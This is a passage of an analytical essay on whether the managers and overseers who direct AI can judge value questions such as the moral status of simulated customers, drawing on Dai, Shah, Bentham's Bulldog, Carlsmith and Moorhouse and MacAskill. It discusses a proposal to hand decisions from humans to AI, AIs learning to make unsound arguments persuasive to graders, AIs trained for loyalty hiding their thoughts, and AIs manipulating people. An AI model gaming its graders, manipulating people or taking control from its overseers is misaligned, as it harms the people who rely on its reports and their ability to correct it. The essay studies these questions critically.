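They did find a different effect on judgements about principles. Half the participants read a version of the footbridge case in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor, so that nobody touches him. Later, all participants considered whether harming one person to help several others is morally better or worse if done face to face. Of the philosophers who had read about the lever, 32% said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. So the choice of example can slightly influence judgements about a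 general principle, but there is only weak evidence that the order of examples does.

In a comment, the moral philosopher Mike Otsuka suggests that order may have influenced the whole profession. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop case, the side track leads back to the five people, and the trolley would still kill them if it did not hit the one person first. Many moral philosophers think switching the trolley is permissible here too. Otsuka suspects that this is because Thomson introduced the case alongside the ordinary trolley problem. When he showed undergraduates a bridge case and then his own variant of the loop, most of those who gave an opinion thought switching was wrong. This was a show of hands in a lecture, which is weak evidence, but an order effect could last for decades in the way he suggests without anyone noticing it.

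In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman noticed no strong relationship between authors' conclusions and the order in which they presented the cases. They would not expect someone like Thomson to change her mind about the trolley problem because of the order of two questions, though they have yet to find a level of expertise that protects people from the effect. Question order seldom mattered elsewhere in the 2020 survey, which suggests that most of philosophers' general views are steadier than their verdicts on the trolley problem.

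The experiments therefore favour the hypothesis of bad reasoning, but less than they first seem to, because philosophers who reason well from thin evidence might also waver on cases designed to be difficult. In the earlier example with four hypotheses, such findings were assumed to be three times as likely if people reason badly, which raised the chance of bad reasoning from 33% to 60%. If they are only one and a half times as likely, the chance rises to about 43%.

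The company's managers could use the experimenters' method when they ask for advice. They could tell half of their philosophers that the plan would delete ten million customers, and the other half that it would give ten million customers a short life they would not otherwise have had. Both descriptions are accurate. If the two halves gave very different advice, the managers would know that the wording had influenced it, and they could ask each half to explain its argument in full and respond to the other description.

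## From philosophers to the people who direct AI

Even if a company asks philosophers for advice, the decision rests with its managers, who have no training in philosophy and are trying to launch a product. Premise 4 is that such people do no better than philosophers on value questions. Premise 5 is that AI systems will present them with value questions on which much depends. Wei Dai combined versions of both premises in a short 2019 post, which starts from the difficulty of the questions rather than from philosophers' disagreement about them.

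### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai thinks a good long-term future depends on how these hard questions are answered, and in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* he lists five ways in which AI could still turn out well. He thought of the first three, and other people later suggested the last two.

1. People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
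2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build an AI that can solve the problems itself.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulated humans.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before anyone colonises space. Humans, perhaps with help from AIs, then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, a period known as the *long reflection*.
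5. AIs remain *corrigible*, which means that they accept correction from their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. Enough users have to care, and nobody's ignorance can cause a disaster in the meantime.

Dai expects something to go wrong on the way to each of these, though he doesn't call any of them impossible. His reasons are that developers compete, people find it hard to coordinate, and powerful AI could corrupt the values of the people it serves.

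Only one of Dai's five plans has to succeed, whereas the argument from disagreement fails if any of its premises is false. If each plan had an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But the obstacles he mentions threaten several plans at once. A race between developers would leave no time to solve philosophy in advance and would also prevent the pause for reflection. If one obstacle is likely to block all five plans, having five is not much better than having one.

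In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a reader called Shmi objected that lists of the only possible solutions usually show a lack of imagination. Dai replied that his list covered the approaches people had thought of so far, and that if people search for some time and find only difficult ones, the problem is probably difficult. Shmi accepted this as some evidence but gave an example from physics. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, has a mathematical flaw that led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years. The flaw remains, but the theory became the most precise in physics. People might similarly make AI safe without settling the philosophy.

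Physicists could keep using the theory despite its flaw because experiments kept confirming its predictions. A manager who relies on a flawed theory of which programs can suffer gets no such confirmation, so she can't tell whether the flaw matters.

### Population ethics in numbers

In population ethics, two respectable answers can be very far apart. According to *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, "impossibility theorems" show that no theory in this field can satisfy a certain set of axioms, even though each axiom seems obvious. Any theory a principal adopts will therefore have some consequence that looks wrong.

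*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) discusses the two views that Bentham's Bulldog used to estimate the stakes. On the total view, *n* people who each have lifetime wellbeing *w* are worth *n* × *w*. On a critical-level view with a critical level of *c*, they are worth *n* × (*w* − *c*), so a life below that level subtracts value even if the person is glad to be alive.

Suppose a civilisation has a fixed stock of resources, and doubling a life's wellbeing takes four times the resources. It can support 400 billion lives at a wellbeing of 1, the lowest level it will consider, or 400/*w*² billion lives at any higher level *w*. The critical level is 10. These numbers are invented, but they let us work out which future is best on each view.

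| Wellbeing per life | Lives (billions) | Value on the total view (billions) | Value on the critical-level view (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | −3,600 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | −80 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 7.5 |

On the total view, the best future has 400 billion lives that are barely good. On the critical-level view, it has one billion lives at a wellbeing of 20, which totalists regard as a waste of 95% of what the civilisation could have achieved. Choosing the totalists' future if the critical-level view is correct would be a worse mistake, because by critical-level standards that future is far worse than an empty universe, and its harm is 360 times as large as the good in the best future on that view.

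Compromising between the two views does not help much. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance, and assumes both measure value in the same units, should act as if the critical level were 5. She would then choose four billion lives at a wellbeing of 10. Totalists would say she had lost 90% of the possible value, and critical-level theorists would say she had achieved nothing.

The company faces a small version of this problem even if its simulated customers enjoy their short lives. Suppose each of the ten million has a lifetime wellbeing of 2. Running them adds 20 million units of value on the total view, but subtracts 80 million on a view with a critical level of 10. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly point out that a future full of happy digital beings, each run for one task and then shut down, might have negative value on a critical-level view.

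### How much value depends on being right

*No Easy Eutopia* is part of the essay series *Better Futures*, which argues that most of the value at stake in the long-term future lies in a narrow range of outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *mostly great* if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. They discuss about a dozen issues on which one mistake might prevent a mostly great future, and some of these issues have no obviously safe choice. For example, if people treat digital minds as property, they may neglect the interests of nearly everyone who will ever exist, but if they give digital minds full voting rights, these minds may soon outnumber humans and take control of society. That would be a great loss if something about human values is especially important.

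To show how much a single mistake can matter, they imagine that the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has about 3% of the maximum value. A future better than three quarters of the others has 3.4%, and one better than 99.9% of them has 48%. A civilisation that scored 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth would get 5%.

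These results depend on multiplying the factors. If we added them instead, the civilisation would lose only a fifth of the possible value by failing completely on one of the five. Multiplication seems right for some pairs of goods, since a billion lives are worth little if none of them is worth living. It is less obvious that a happy, free and just society loses nearly all of its possible value because it chose the wrong population size.

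Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion isn't intuitive. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy and free people, no war and very little suffering. They define amounts of value by gambles, so if this society achieves less than half of what is possible, a gamble with even chances of the best feasible future and extinction would be better. Many people would think it mad to take that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views on which common-sense utopia comes close to the best have serious problems. For example, if value keeps rising in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because we could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies.

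William_S had raised much the same issue in 2019, in the comments on Dai's post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He suggested that people might easily solve philosophy well enough for a "pretty good future", even if an optimal one were very hard or impossible to reach. Dai conceded a significant chance of this. For instance, humans might be unable to influence universes larger or richer than our own, in which case they would lose nothing by never working out how they should. But he didn't think that anyone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should count on such luck. William_S concluded that Dai had given a good reason to put more effort into philosophy, because people might otherwise lose a great deal of value, but had not shown that a fairly good future required it.

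That also seems the right conclusion to draw from *Better Futures*. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the essays' authors warns that a future with a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible one can sound barren by comparison, even though it may be far better than the present world. A principal who wants to avoid disaster needs much less philosophical competence than one who wants the best possible outcome.

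### Why principals may do worse than philosophers

Dai and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah disagreed about who the principals would be. Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI and hoped that most of the power would stay with overseers inside the companies, while governments stopped ordinary users from seriously harming anyone else. Dai answered that companies competing for customers would have to give users what they asked for. He added that if the companies did keep control, their staff might be corrupted by the enormous power they held. Shah agreed that this was a problem.

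None of these people has much philosophical training, but that may matter less than it seems. In the experiments on moral puzzles, the order of the cases swayed academics from other fields no more than it swayed philosophers, so the managers' first reactions to a case are probably about as good as a philosopher's. They are likely to be worse at following a long argument and finding the faulty step, since philosophers get more practice at that. They will also have less time, because they may have to reach a conclusion about digital minds within days, while a philosopher can spend ten years on the subject without reaching one.

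The people who direct AI also cannot look up an agreed answer to value questions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill asked what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like, and said that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue".

The managers also have a financial reason to be convinced that the simulated customers don't matter, because the company saves money if they don't. They can also choose whom to ask. Suppose that 40% of qualified philosophers would say that the test is harmless. If the managers consult five of them separately and act on the first favourable opinion, they have a 92% chance of getting one (1 − 0.6⁵). Even if every adviser is honest and competent, the managers could get approval this way for almost anything that a large minority of philosophers accept.

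Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series, similarly describes how politicians usually pick advisers who share their general outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. People may use AI advisers in the same way. The essay also distinguishes wanting a particular good, such as less poverty, from wanting to do whatever is best, even if that turns out to be unexpected. It suggests that few people have much of the second motive. If so, many people who direct AI will never ask the questions that philosophers disagree about.

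### Choosing between experts

A manager who does want the right answer has to decide which philosopher to believe. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this as the problem of a novice facing two experts who disagree. The novice can't assess their claims directly, because she lacks the expertise. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence she might use instead: how well each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, their qualifications, any interests that might bias them, and their track records.

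A patient choosing between two surgeons can learn a good deal from these checks, but the managers have more trouble. The functionalist and the dualist they consulted have equally good degrees, and each can answer the other's objections. Counting the philosophers who agree with each would not settle the matter, since neither theory has a majority and many of the opinions come from the same sources. Checking for conflicts of interest would help the managers exclude a philosopher who owns shares in the company, but it probably wouldn't help them choose between the remaining candidates.

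In many fields, a track record is the best evidence of expertise, because novices can often check an expert's predictions even when they can't follow her reasoning. Someone who knows no astronomy can see that an eclipse happened on the day an astronomer said it would. The managers have no similar way to check whether a philosopher has been right about which beings can suffer. They could check related matters, such as whether she has described opposing arguments fairly or noticed factual errors, and learn something about her care and honesty. But both sides include careful and honest philosophers.

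The managers could still learn from Goldman's problem. When two credible experts disagree and the managers can't tell which is right, they have good reason to treat the question as open, and they need no skill in philosophy to see that. The mildest conclusion of the argument from disagreement, that principals should be cautious, requires only that they recognize this.

### Agreement and institutions

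Principals may also have an easier task than philosophers, because people who disagree about theory often agree about what to do. Nearly every account of wellbeing supports curing painful diseases, and a hospital can do this without knowing what ultimately makes a life go well. Forethought accepts that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and freedom, but expects this agreement to weaken as technology improves. People agree about these goods partly because they are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone is healthy and rich, hedonists might want to create beings in constant bliss, while people who value friendship and knowledge would think such lives nearly worthless. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

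This objection is stronger against relying on common sense in the distant future than against relying on it now. The company still has easy improvements to make that supporters of all the main theories of wellbeing would accept, such as leaving out the states that resemble distress.

Institutions can also make acceptable decisions when their members disagree about the reasons. Judges who think punishment should deter crime and judges who think criminals deserve to suffer can apply the same sentencing law. Countries with different religions and political systems adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without settling why people have rights. Procedures such as appeals, elections and a free press may matter more than anyone's theory, because they let people correct mistakes.

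But these procedures work best when the victims of a mistake can complain. Forethought points out that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others, which chickens in factory farms can't do. Developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. The simulated customers are in a similar position, because only the people running the test hear from them, and those people would take a complaint as feedback on the product.

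People with different values can also trade. Forethought imagines that most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A small group with the right values could therefore achieve a lot without persuading anyone else. Trade works less well between groups that want to use the same resources for different things, and threats could make it harmful. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from people who do. According to the essay, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of its potential. He now puts it at 5–10%, partly because of the prospect of trade. These are personal judgements, but the change shows how much may depend on institutions rather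 than on most people finding the right theory.

### Postponing and reversing decisions

Principals do not have to answer a question that they can safely leave to their successors. Suppose that storing the ten million customers for a decade would cost the company $200,000. If there is a 5% chance that deleting them would be a serious wrong and, if so, a 50% chance that people will find this out within the decade, storage would save an expected 250,000 of them from wrongful deletion, at 80 cents each. The managers can judge this a good bargain without taking a side on consciousness. The numbers are invented, but storage would still be a good bargain across a wide range of them.

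Storage keeps only one option open, however. If the customers suffered during the test, nothing done later will undo it, and postponing the next test will cost the company sales. Keeping options open is most useful, and most expensive, before the programs are run.

The long reflection would apply the same idea to humanity as a whole. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai says it would probably need at least a hundred years. It would be difficult to make everyone wait that long. If ten powers could each break an agreement to wait, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in any year, the chance that the agreement would last a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. For a 90% chance, each power's risk would have to fall to about 0.01% a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if AI causes an industrial explosion, people could begin to claim resources outside the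 solar system within years or decades, and the first claims may cover everything humanity will ever be able to reach.

Dai also doubts that principals would remain fit to decide while they waited. A corrigible AI in a fast-changing world would have to ask them about many things, and the questions might distort their values. Shah replied that the same thoughts would presumably corrupt people who came up with them unaided. He added that the AI could help people work out which questions are dangerous before asking them those questions. Dai thought this would involve solving hard philosophical problems, so it would rely on the ability people were waiting to acquire.

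Postponement is therefore a strong answer for decisions like the company's, which one organisation can delay with little loss, but a weaker one for the settlement of space, where a single defector could decide the matter for everyone.

### Handing the decisions to AI

If principals judge badly and can't always wait, they might do better to let AI decide. Bentham's Bulldog argued for this in June 2026, drawing more on the history of moral error than on philosophers' disagreement. Nearly every past society practised some form of oppression, fought needless wars or tortured people, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid such mistakes. He doubts that AI advice would correct enough of our mistakes. People already accept the advice they find easy to accept, so their remaining errors will tend to be the ones they most dislike correcting.

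He compares three kinds of future: one that follows the right values, one that follows a compromise among reasonable values, and one that nobody steers toward any values. He guesses that the compromise has less than 10% of the value of the first, and that the unguided future has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. He expects that if humans keep control, they will end up with the unguided future.

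Whether to hand over depends heavily on guesses about how bad a failed handover would be, as well as how badly humans would govern. Suppose the unguided future is worth 1 and the compromise 10. If a failed handover would be worth 0, handing over has the higher expected value when its chance of producing the compromise exceeds 10%. But a failed handover could be worth less than 0, for example if the AIs filled space with suffering. If it were worth −10, the chance of success would have to exceed 55%.

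Besides alignment and testing, Bentham's Bulldog would require the AIs to be consistent in what they want and unwilling to lock in their current values. He answers several objections to a handover even on these conditions, including that humans would lose their say. He replies that nearly all future beings may be digital, so a world run by humans could disenfranchise far more beings. He adds that the handover could happen gradually as digital minds gained political rights, and that humans could keep the solar system and leave the AIs to decide about more distant resources. His reply is strong if digital minds are conscious and numerous. If they are not conscious, humans would have given up control for the sake of beings with no interests.

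Another worry is that a company or government could design the AIs to serve its own ends. He suggests an international project, or a rule that AIs from several competing developers must agree on a plan before it goes ahead. Requiring agreement would help against a single corrupt developer, but less so if the AIs learned the same mistakes from similar data or if someone could secretly alter all of them, because their votes then wouldn't be independent.

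People might also want to keep a human veto. Bentham's Bulldog objects that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would not play better if a beginner could veto his moves. That is true, but we know how good Carlsen is because he wins games. If we had only his word against that of other players, the veto would look more sensible.

The hardest objection concerns reversibility. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to include a legal process for humans to take back control. He also argues that leaving power with humans is risky, because humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. In a podcast by Forethought, which gives his name as Matthew Adelstein, he and Moorhouse discussed whether a handover should be reversible or whether people should "tie ourselves to the mast". The two risks do seem importantly different. Humans who keep power can hand it over next year if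 they change their minds. After a handover to much more capable AIs, taking it back would depend on the AIs' willingness to obey the law that allows it.

A handover also requires AIs that are both aligned and good at philosophy, and Dai argued in December 2025 that these aims conflict. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be unsure what they are. An AI that is unsure can't be certain that it ought to do what humans want. If there are objective moral truths, for example, it may have a duty to follow them when humans are wrong. Training an AI to be completely loyal may therefore teach it to avoid or hide such thoughts, and so make it a worse philosopher.

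One possible solution is to have one system do philosophical research without any power to act on its conclusions, while others carry out instructions without trying to do philosophy. This would ease the conflict that Dai describes, but it would also return the decision to humans. The company's managers would receive a report arguing that their customers can suffer, and perhaps another from a rival system arguing that they can't. As novices, the managers would again have to choose between experts.

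## Whether AI help would make up for the weakness

Premise 6 is that help from AI will not repair the weakness in human judgement. An AI that could tell the company's managers which of two conflicting reports to believe would solve their problem, but somebody would have to recognise that its philosophy was good before they could rely on it.

### The exchange between Shah and Dai

In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Rohin Shah hoped that corrigible AI would "just work" if enough of its overseers cared about getting philosophy right. They would tell the AI they worried about their values drifting, and it would take care not to corrupt those values. Dai wanted more protection. One remedy he favoured was to solve metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works, well enough for an AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Another was an AI that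 was guided by idealised versions of humans and could undo any damage to its user's values afterwards.

Shah asked why the overseers and their AI couldn't work on metaphilosophy together, since a capable assistant should make the job easier. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and that if people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, the AI probably won't help much, at least compared with how much it speeds up technology. Shah thought this could mean that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, which would be no argument for working on it now. It could also mean that AI will fail because humans haven't tried, but he saw no reason to believe that, because people can tell an AI that they care about a problem they have neglected.

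They also disagreed about whether AI would widen the gap between technological and philosophical progress. Shah thought the gap might even shrink, because humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy and AI therefore has more room to improve on them, though he called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. He added that developers can train AI on the large amount of philosophy already online. Dai guessed that there are at least ten times as many papers in science and engineering as in philosophy. More importantly, scientists can find their mistakes through experiments, so developers can train AI much more intensively in science. He also expected developers to spend more on technical ability, because customers pay for it.

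Shah was optimistic mainly because developers seemed likely to produce AI by a process resembling the one that produced human minds, so its abilities should have a similar profile. Dai accepted that this might happen, but he thought it risky to count on it because nobody understands why humans developed philosophical ability. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument. Dai also asked how anyone would know whether an AI that seemed to help with philosophy was really helping.

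That last question seems to be the important one. People can benefit from help with a problem they couldn't solve themselves, just as a student can follow a proof she could never have found. Shah's plan therefore requires overseers who can check what the AI tells them, but they don't already have to be good philosophers.

### What the graders can see

Developers train language models partly by rewarding the answers that human graders prefer. Suppose a third of an AI's arguments about digital minds are sound, and graders approve 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. An approved argument then has an even chance of being sound, so the graders' approval is useful. But if training rewards approval, the AI may learn to make its unsound arguments more convincing. Once graders approve 80% of those as well, an approved argument has only a one-in-three chance of being sound, the same as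 an argument nobody has graded. The graders would notice only that they now approved 80% of the AI's arguments instead of 53%.

Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators were once notoriously bad at. They could paint beautiful landscapes but gave people six fingers or two thumbs. One suggested reason was that good pictures of hands were a tiny part of the training data, and Dai thinks the same is true of good philosophy. People understand how hands work, can photograph more of them and can spot a bad picture of one immediately, but they have none of these advantages with philosophy. In a later comment, Dai reported that image generators had become much better at hands, as we would expect if feedback makes the difference.

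One reader doubted that philosophy needed special attention. The reader thought AI might learn it from books and human grading, as it learns other subjects, and that people would not give power to an AI they knew was bad at philosophy, just as they would not employ one they knew was bad at mathematics. The reader also argued that answers that merely look good are a general danger, and equally a problem in economic policy. Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He was more worried that they would permanently lock in their present values, or that AIs trained to persuade would manipulate them with bad philosophical arguments. He said he was "pretty uncertain" about many of the details.

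The reader is right that the problem is general, but the comparison with mathematics supports Dai. People notice that an AI is bad at mathematics because its proofs fail. Another reader pointed out that almost everyone agrees on which hands look wrong, but knew of no similar test for philosophy. An AI graded mostly by functionalists might learn to say that the company's customers can suffer, while one graded mostly by dualists might learn to deny it, and both would pass their own graders' tests.

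### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers could start a process that soon produces AIs better at philosophy than they are. The philosophers would design tests and grade AIs' reasoning, and developers would improve the AIs until they were somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on. The plan works only if each judge can recognise philosophy better than its own. He thinks people generally can. For example, it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to write at his level.

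Many of the qualities that make philosophy good seem nearly as hard to check as to produce. A reader can see that an argument answers an objection she had thought unanswerable, but whether the argument is sound also depends on objections that nobody has raised yet. A chess player can check a forced checkmate far more easily than she can find one. But to confirm that a quiet move is the best on the board, she has to search for the opponent's replies herself, which is most of the work of finding the move. Checking an argument about the big questions is usually more like confirming the quiet move, because the reader has to search for the objections herself.

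People may also be less careful when they check a text than when they write one. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents the worry that philosophers who let a language model draft their work easily accept words that are only roughly right, when they might have chosen better ones themselves. The worry is about prose, but a grader could accept a slightly wrong premise in the same way.

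Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about grading. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, they claim that people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions, especially when they know what each argument is responding to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it has trouble with infinite amounts of welfare. Utilitarians and their critics can agree that the objection is sensible if Alice has ignored the issue, and nearly irrelevant if she has limited her theory to finite cases.

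Bentham's Bulldog also wants philosophers to grade the AIs' reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusions. This partly answers the worry about graders from rival schools, since university examiners often give high marks to essays whose conclusions they reject. But if the AIs improve only in the skills that all schools admire, they may end up defending every school's theory brilliantly. He accepts that the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case making the AIs better at philosophy would not reveal who is right.

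He replies that someone competent enough in biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and presumably the same goes for some moral theories. He adds that people know many things that a perfectly consistent opponent could deny, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with signs of age. So philosophical skill must involve more than consistency. That is a good point, but the biological example is less convincing, because biologists came to agree about evolution with the help of fossils and experiments, and ethicists have nothing comparable.

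Mistakes could also build up along the ladder. If each of 20 generations has a 95% chance of choosing a successor that really is better, the chance that all 20 choose correctly is about 36%. A later judge might notice an earlier mistake and correct it, but a judge that had inherited the mistake would probably reward it. In Forethought's podcast interview with Bentham's Bulldog, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this sort of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. They also discussed the danger that selecting against moral conclusions humans find weird could fix something mediocre in place. For example, graders in 1700 might have marked an AI down for condemning slavery.

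### Choosing methods on questions with answers

Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different *epistemic constitution*, a set of rules for forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in how heavily they rely on intuitions about particular cases rather than broad principles, or in how much they favor simple theories over a close fit with the data. They would compete on questions in mathematics, science and forecasting whose answers people can check. People would then ask the winners about ethics and consciousness.

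A functionalist and a dualist could agree on who won a forecasting competition despite their philosophical disagreement. The weakness is in the last step, trusting the winner on ethics. Two AIs could reason identically in every checkable subject but differ in ethics, where one gives up a simple theory when it clashes with a strong intuition about a case and the other keeps the theory. They would tie in every competition but disagree about whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people.

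Bentham's Bulldog recognises this danger. He says simplicity might matter more in science than in ethics, and good reasoning might not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions. He hopes the training that makes AIs accurate in other areas would also improve their intuitions. For example, humans often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't. This might help an AI take ten million customers more seriously than ten, but only if it had already concluded that one customer matters.

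How well the methods carry over also depends on how much philosophy differs from other subjects. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes Williamson's view that it differs much less than many people believe. He counts philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. If he is right, an AI that excels at other sciences has a better chance of excelling at philosophy. But similar methods would not give philosophers anything like a proof to check.

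Nick Byrd's study is in effect a small-scale version of Shulman's test, with the reflection questions as the competition. High scores did not correlate with a preference for either consequentialism or deontology, so the competition would not have helped anyone choose between them. But a short reflection test is a much weaker selection method than the one Shulman has in mind.

### Agreement among AI systems

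Bentham's Bulldog would combine these methods and trust the AIs where they agree. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached it independently, but language models learn from much of the same human writing. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how often 105 of them give the same answers. It ranked them by *surprisal*, which is −log₂ p for an answer with probability p. If a quarter of the other models give an answer, its surprisal is two bits. The least predictable model averaged 5.3 bits, and 32% of its answers were given by no other model. The fifteenth least predictable model averaged only 2.1 bits, with 1% of its answers unique, and the remaining 90 models were even more predictable.

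Choosing a word is very different from evaluating an argument, so models might be either more or less independent in philosophy. If every pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula for correlated votes implies that 105 models would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that people should compare AIs that reason in very different ways, because agreement among them would be stronger evidence. That would help with mistakes that come from a particular method, but less with mistakes in the writing that all the AIs learned from, such as the bias against digital minds that Dale and Saad imagine.

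The AIs might also disagree with one another, as philosophers do. Bentham's Bulldog expects this if future AIs are just smarter versions of today's, and thinks most of the possible value of the future would then probably be lost. He gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if people can't, he thinks AIs will probably come closer to the right answers than humans. This may be enough for many decisions, but managers who trust AIs only where they agree would get no help on the questions where they disagree.

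He also considers whether an AI would have to be conscious to understand consciousness. He replies that AIs can learn human intuitions from their training data, and that current models' answers already reflect the intuition that pointless pain is bad. He adds that if this isn't enough, people could build conscious AIs and ask them. The managers couldn't do this, because they would need to know which programs are conscious before choosing an adviser.

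### Philosophy that humans would endorse

Carlsmith aims for AIs that do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the sort that humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks of philosophy partly as a way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. Even where no single extension is correct, as perhaps with experiments on pigs, people may care a great deal about extending the concepts in a way they would accept. Teaching an AI philosophy could then be less like teaching it mathematics and more like raising it in a particular culture.

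He separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. A superintelligence would know better than we do how humans would extend their concepts, so he expects AI to have the ability eventually. The harder task is to make the AI reason that way when it acts. It might replace honesty with a slightly different concept, which he calls "schmonesty", and extend that concept by slightly different methods. Its behaviour could then look perfectly honest in familiar cases but become unacceptable in strange ones.

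Humans would also extend their concepts differently from one another. Carlsmith admits this and compares choosing whose philosophy an AI should follow to choosing whose instructions it should follow. People have to make both choices, but he thinks most of the technical work is the same whatever they choose. He is probably right about that, but the choice of philosophy could decide what happens to the simulated customers. An AI that reasoned as the functionalist would on reflection might spare them, while one that followed the dualist might not.

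Carlsmith's target makes the most sense for questions that have no answer independent of human attitudes. Whether the customers feel pain does not seem to be such a question. An AI that reproduced human philosophy perfectly could still repeat a human mistake about which programs can suffer, unless further reflection would have led humans to correct it.

He accepts that philosophy may be even harder to evaluate than long-range forecasting, where people can at least check the same forecaster's predictions about next year. He would train AIs on excellent examples of human reasoning, especially by people facing real decisions, and have the best human judges grade the AIs. Researchers could also let AIs reflect on their ethical views in a safe setting to see how those views change, and could develop tools for inspecting the reasoning behind an answer.

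Above all, Carlsmith would take the problems in order. Developers first need AIs that don't turn against people, and recognising that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives doesn't take sophisticated ethics. Those AIs could then help with the harder philosophy. People would have less to get right at the start, which is a good reason to doubt premise 6. Manipulation is an exception, as Carlsmith says, because the AIs could manipulate people while helping with everything else.

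### Tests of AI philosophy

No test can directly measure how often an AI answers disputed philosophical questions correctly, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. Researchers have instead tested related skills. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short arguments about subjects such as ethics, the mind, decision theory and AI safety. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity and strength, and gave it an overall mark.

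One argument is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". That is wrong, because the premise is only about what she believes. Three raters gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the problem lies in the second premise, since her beliefs can't all be true unless people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave that critique between 0.95 and 1.

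Cooper and colleagues compared models by checking whether each one ranked critiques of the same argument in the same order as their main rater. When a model reversed a pair, its loss was the difference between the rater's two marks, so preferring a critique marked 0.2 to one marked 0.9 gave a loss of 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. A few small models did no better than random. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may do better.

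Letting models reason at length before they answered made little difference. It slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1's average loss, from 0.090 to 0.086, and worsened Claude Sonnet 4's, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where they can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. If they are right, that is a reason to doubt Shulman's plan, which depends on good reasoning carrying over from questions with checkable answers to questions without them.

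The raters agreed closely about Aunt Dahlia and about a critique of an argument for approval voting, with four raters giving that critique overall marks between 0.27 and 0.35, but these are only two examples. When raters differed widely, they discussed why and could add a revised mark. But the team was small, and one rater, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. A model that matches her marks has learned to judge arguments as she does. Her judgement may be very good, but philosophers from other schools might mark differently.

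Models may also have responded to style. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, and these were weak more often than the others, while long critiques by the team were almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written a critique but could often guess. The weak AI critiques don't fairly represent how well AI writes philosophy, though, because the team deliberately included critiques that AI judges disagreed about or had wrongly praised.

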